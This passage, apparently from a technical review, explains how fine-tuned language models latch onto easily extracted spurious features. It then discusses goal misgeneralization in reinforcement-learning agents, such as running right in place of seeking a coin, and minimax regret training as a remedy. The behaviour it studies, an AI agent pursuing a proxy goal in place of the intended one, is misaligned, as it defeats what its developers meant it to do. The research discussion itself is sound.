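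The task with the English sentences was to tell grammatical ones from ungrammatical ones. The core feature was a rule of grammar, such as agreement between subject and verb. The spurious feature was simpler, such as the length of the sentence or whether it began with a word like "often". Lovering and colleagues made 20 pairs of core and spurious features and found the lowest rate of counterexamples at which each model was almost perfect, with an F-score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) above 0.99.

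Models needed fewer counterexamples when the core feature was easier to extract relative to the spurious one. The rank correlation between relative ease and the required rate of counterexamples was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. The models used the core feature even without counterexamples when it was the easier one, but needed high rates when it was much harder. Lovering and colleagues point out that they did not establish cause and effect, which would require changing how easy a feature is to extract before fine-tuning.

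All of these results concern behaviour after fine-tuning. Lovering and colleagues measured how easily the features could be extracted before fine-tuning, but not after. A model that followed sentence length at q = 1% may still have encoded grammar as well as it did before, or fine-tuning may have weakened that encoding.

The same preference seems to arise in other kinds of training. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found that it also occurs when a reward, instead of a set of correct labels, guides the fine-tuning.

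### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The equivalent of a spurious feature is a *proxy goal*, which leads to the same actions as the intended goal in most training levels. Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin, and the coin is nearly always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent could learn to look for the coin or to run to the right. The counterexamples are levels where the coin is somewhere else.

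*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies this problem in three environments: Cheese in the Corner, Cheese on a Dish, and Keys and Chests. It calls a level "distinguishing" if the level separates the intended goal from the proxy. It treats the choice of training objective as the remedy.

Average reward, the usual objective, does little to discourage following the proxy when few levels are distinguishing. If a share q of the levels are distinguishing, and an agent that follows the proxy loses a reward of 1 on each, its average reward is only q below the best possible. At q = 0.1%, training that gets within 1% of the best average reward could produce either this agent or one that pursues the intended goal.

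The alternative objective uses *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. *Minimax* regret training minimises the largest expected regret over every possible mix of levels. For an agent that follows the proxy, the worst mix consists entirely of distinguishing levels, where its regret is 1, so the objective in effect sets q, no matter how rare those levels were at the start. The paper argues that minimising this largest expected regret is necessary to rule out the wrong goal under every possible change in the mix of levels.

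The paper also shows that maximising worst-case reward, instead of minimising worst-case regret, can still produce the wrong goal. This can happen, for example, when some levels are unsolvable, because every agent gets zero reward on them and so has the same worst case. Regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the agent's reward, is zero on unsolvable levels, so they don't hide differences between agents on other levels.

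An agent may also learn less from each counterexample than an image classifier does. A photograph of a duck in a forest comes with the correct label, but an agent that runs to the right and finds no coin learns only that this did not work. It has to find the coin by exploring before it can learn the intended goal from that level. The number of useful counterexamples may therefore be much smaller than the number of distinguishing levels. But if a program generates new levels throughout training, the agent has little chance to memorise them, so the share of distinguishing levels should matter more than their number.

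Rewards and success rates on distinguishing levels measure only behaviour. An agent that runs past the coin may still represent where the coin is, just as a Waterbirds network can represent the bird while classifying images by their background. To test this, researchers could freeze the agent's network, place coins at random, and fit a linear decoder that predicts the coin's position from its internal activity. For comparison, they would need the same measurement from an untrained network and from an agent trained with coins in random places.
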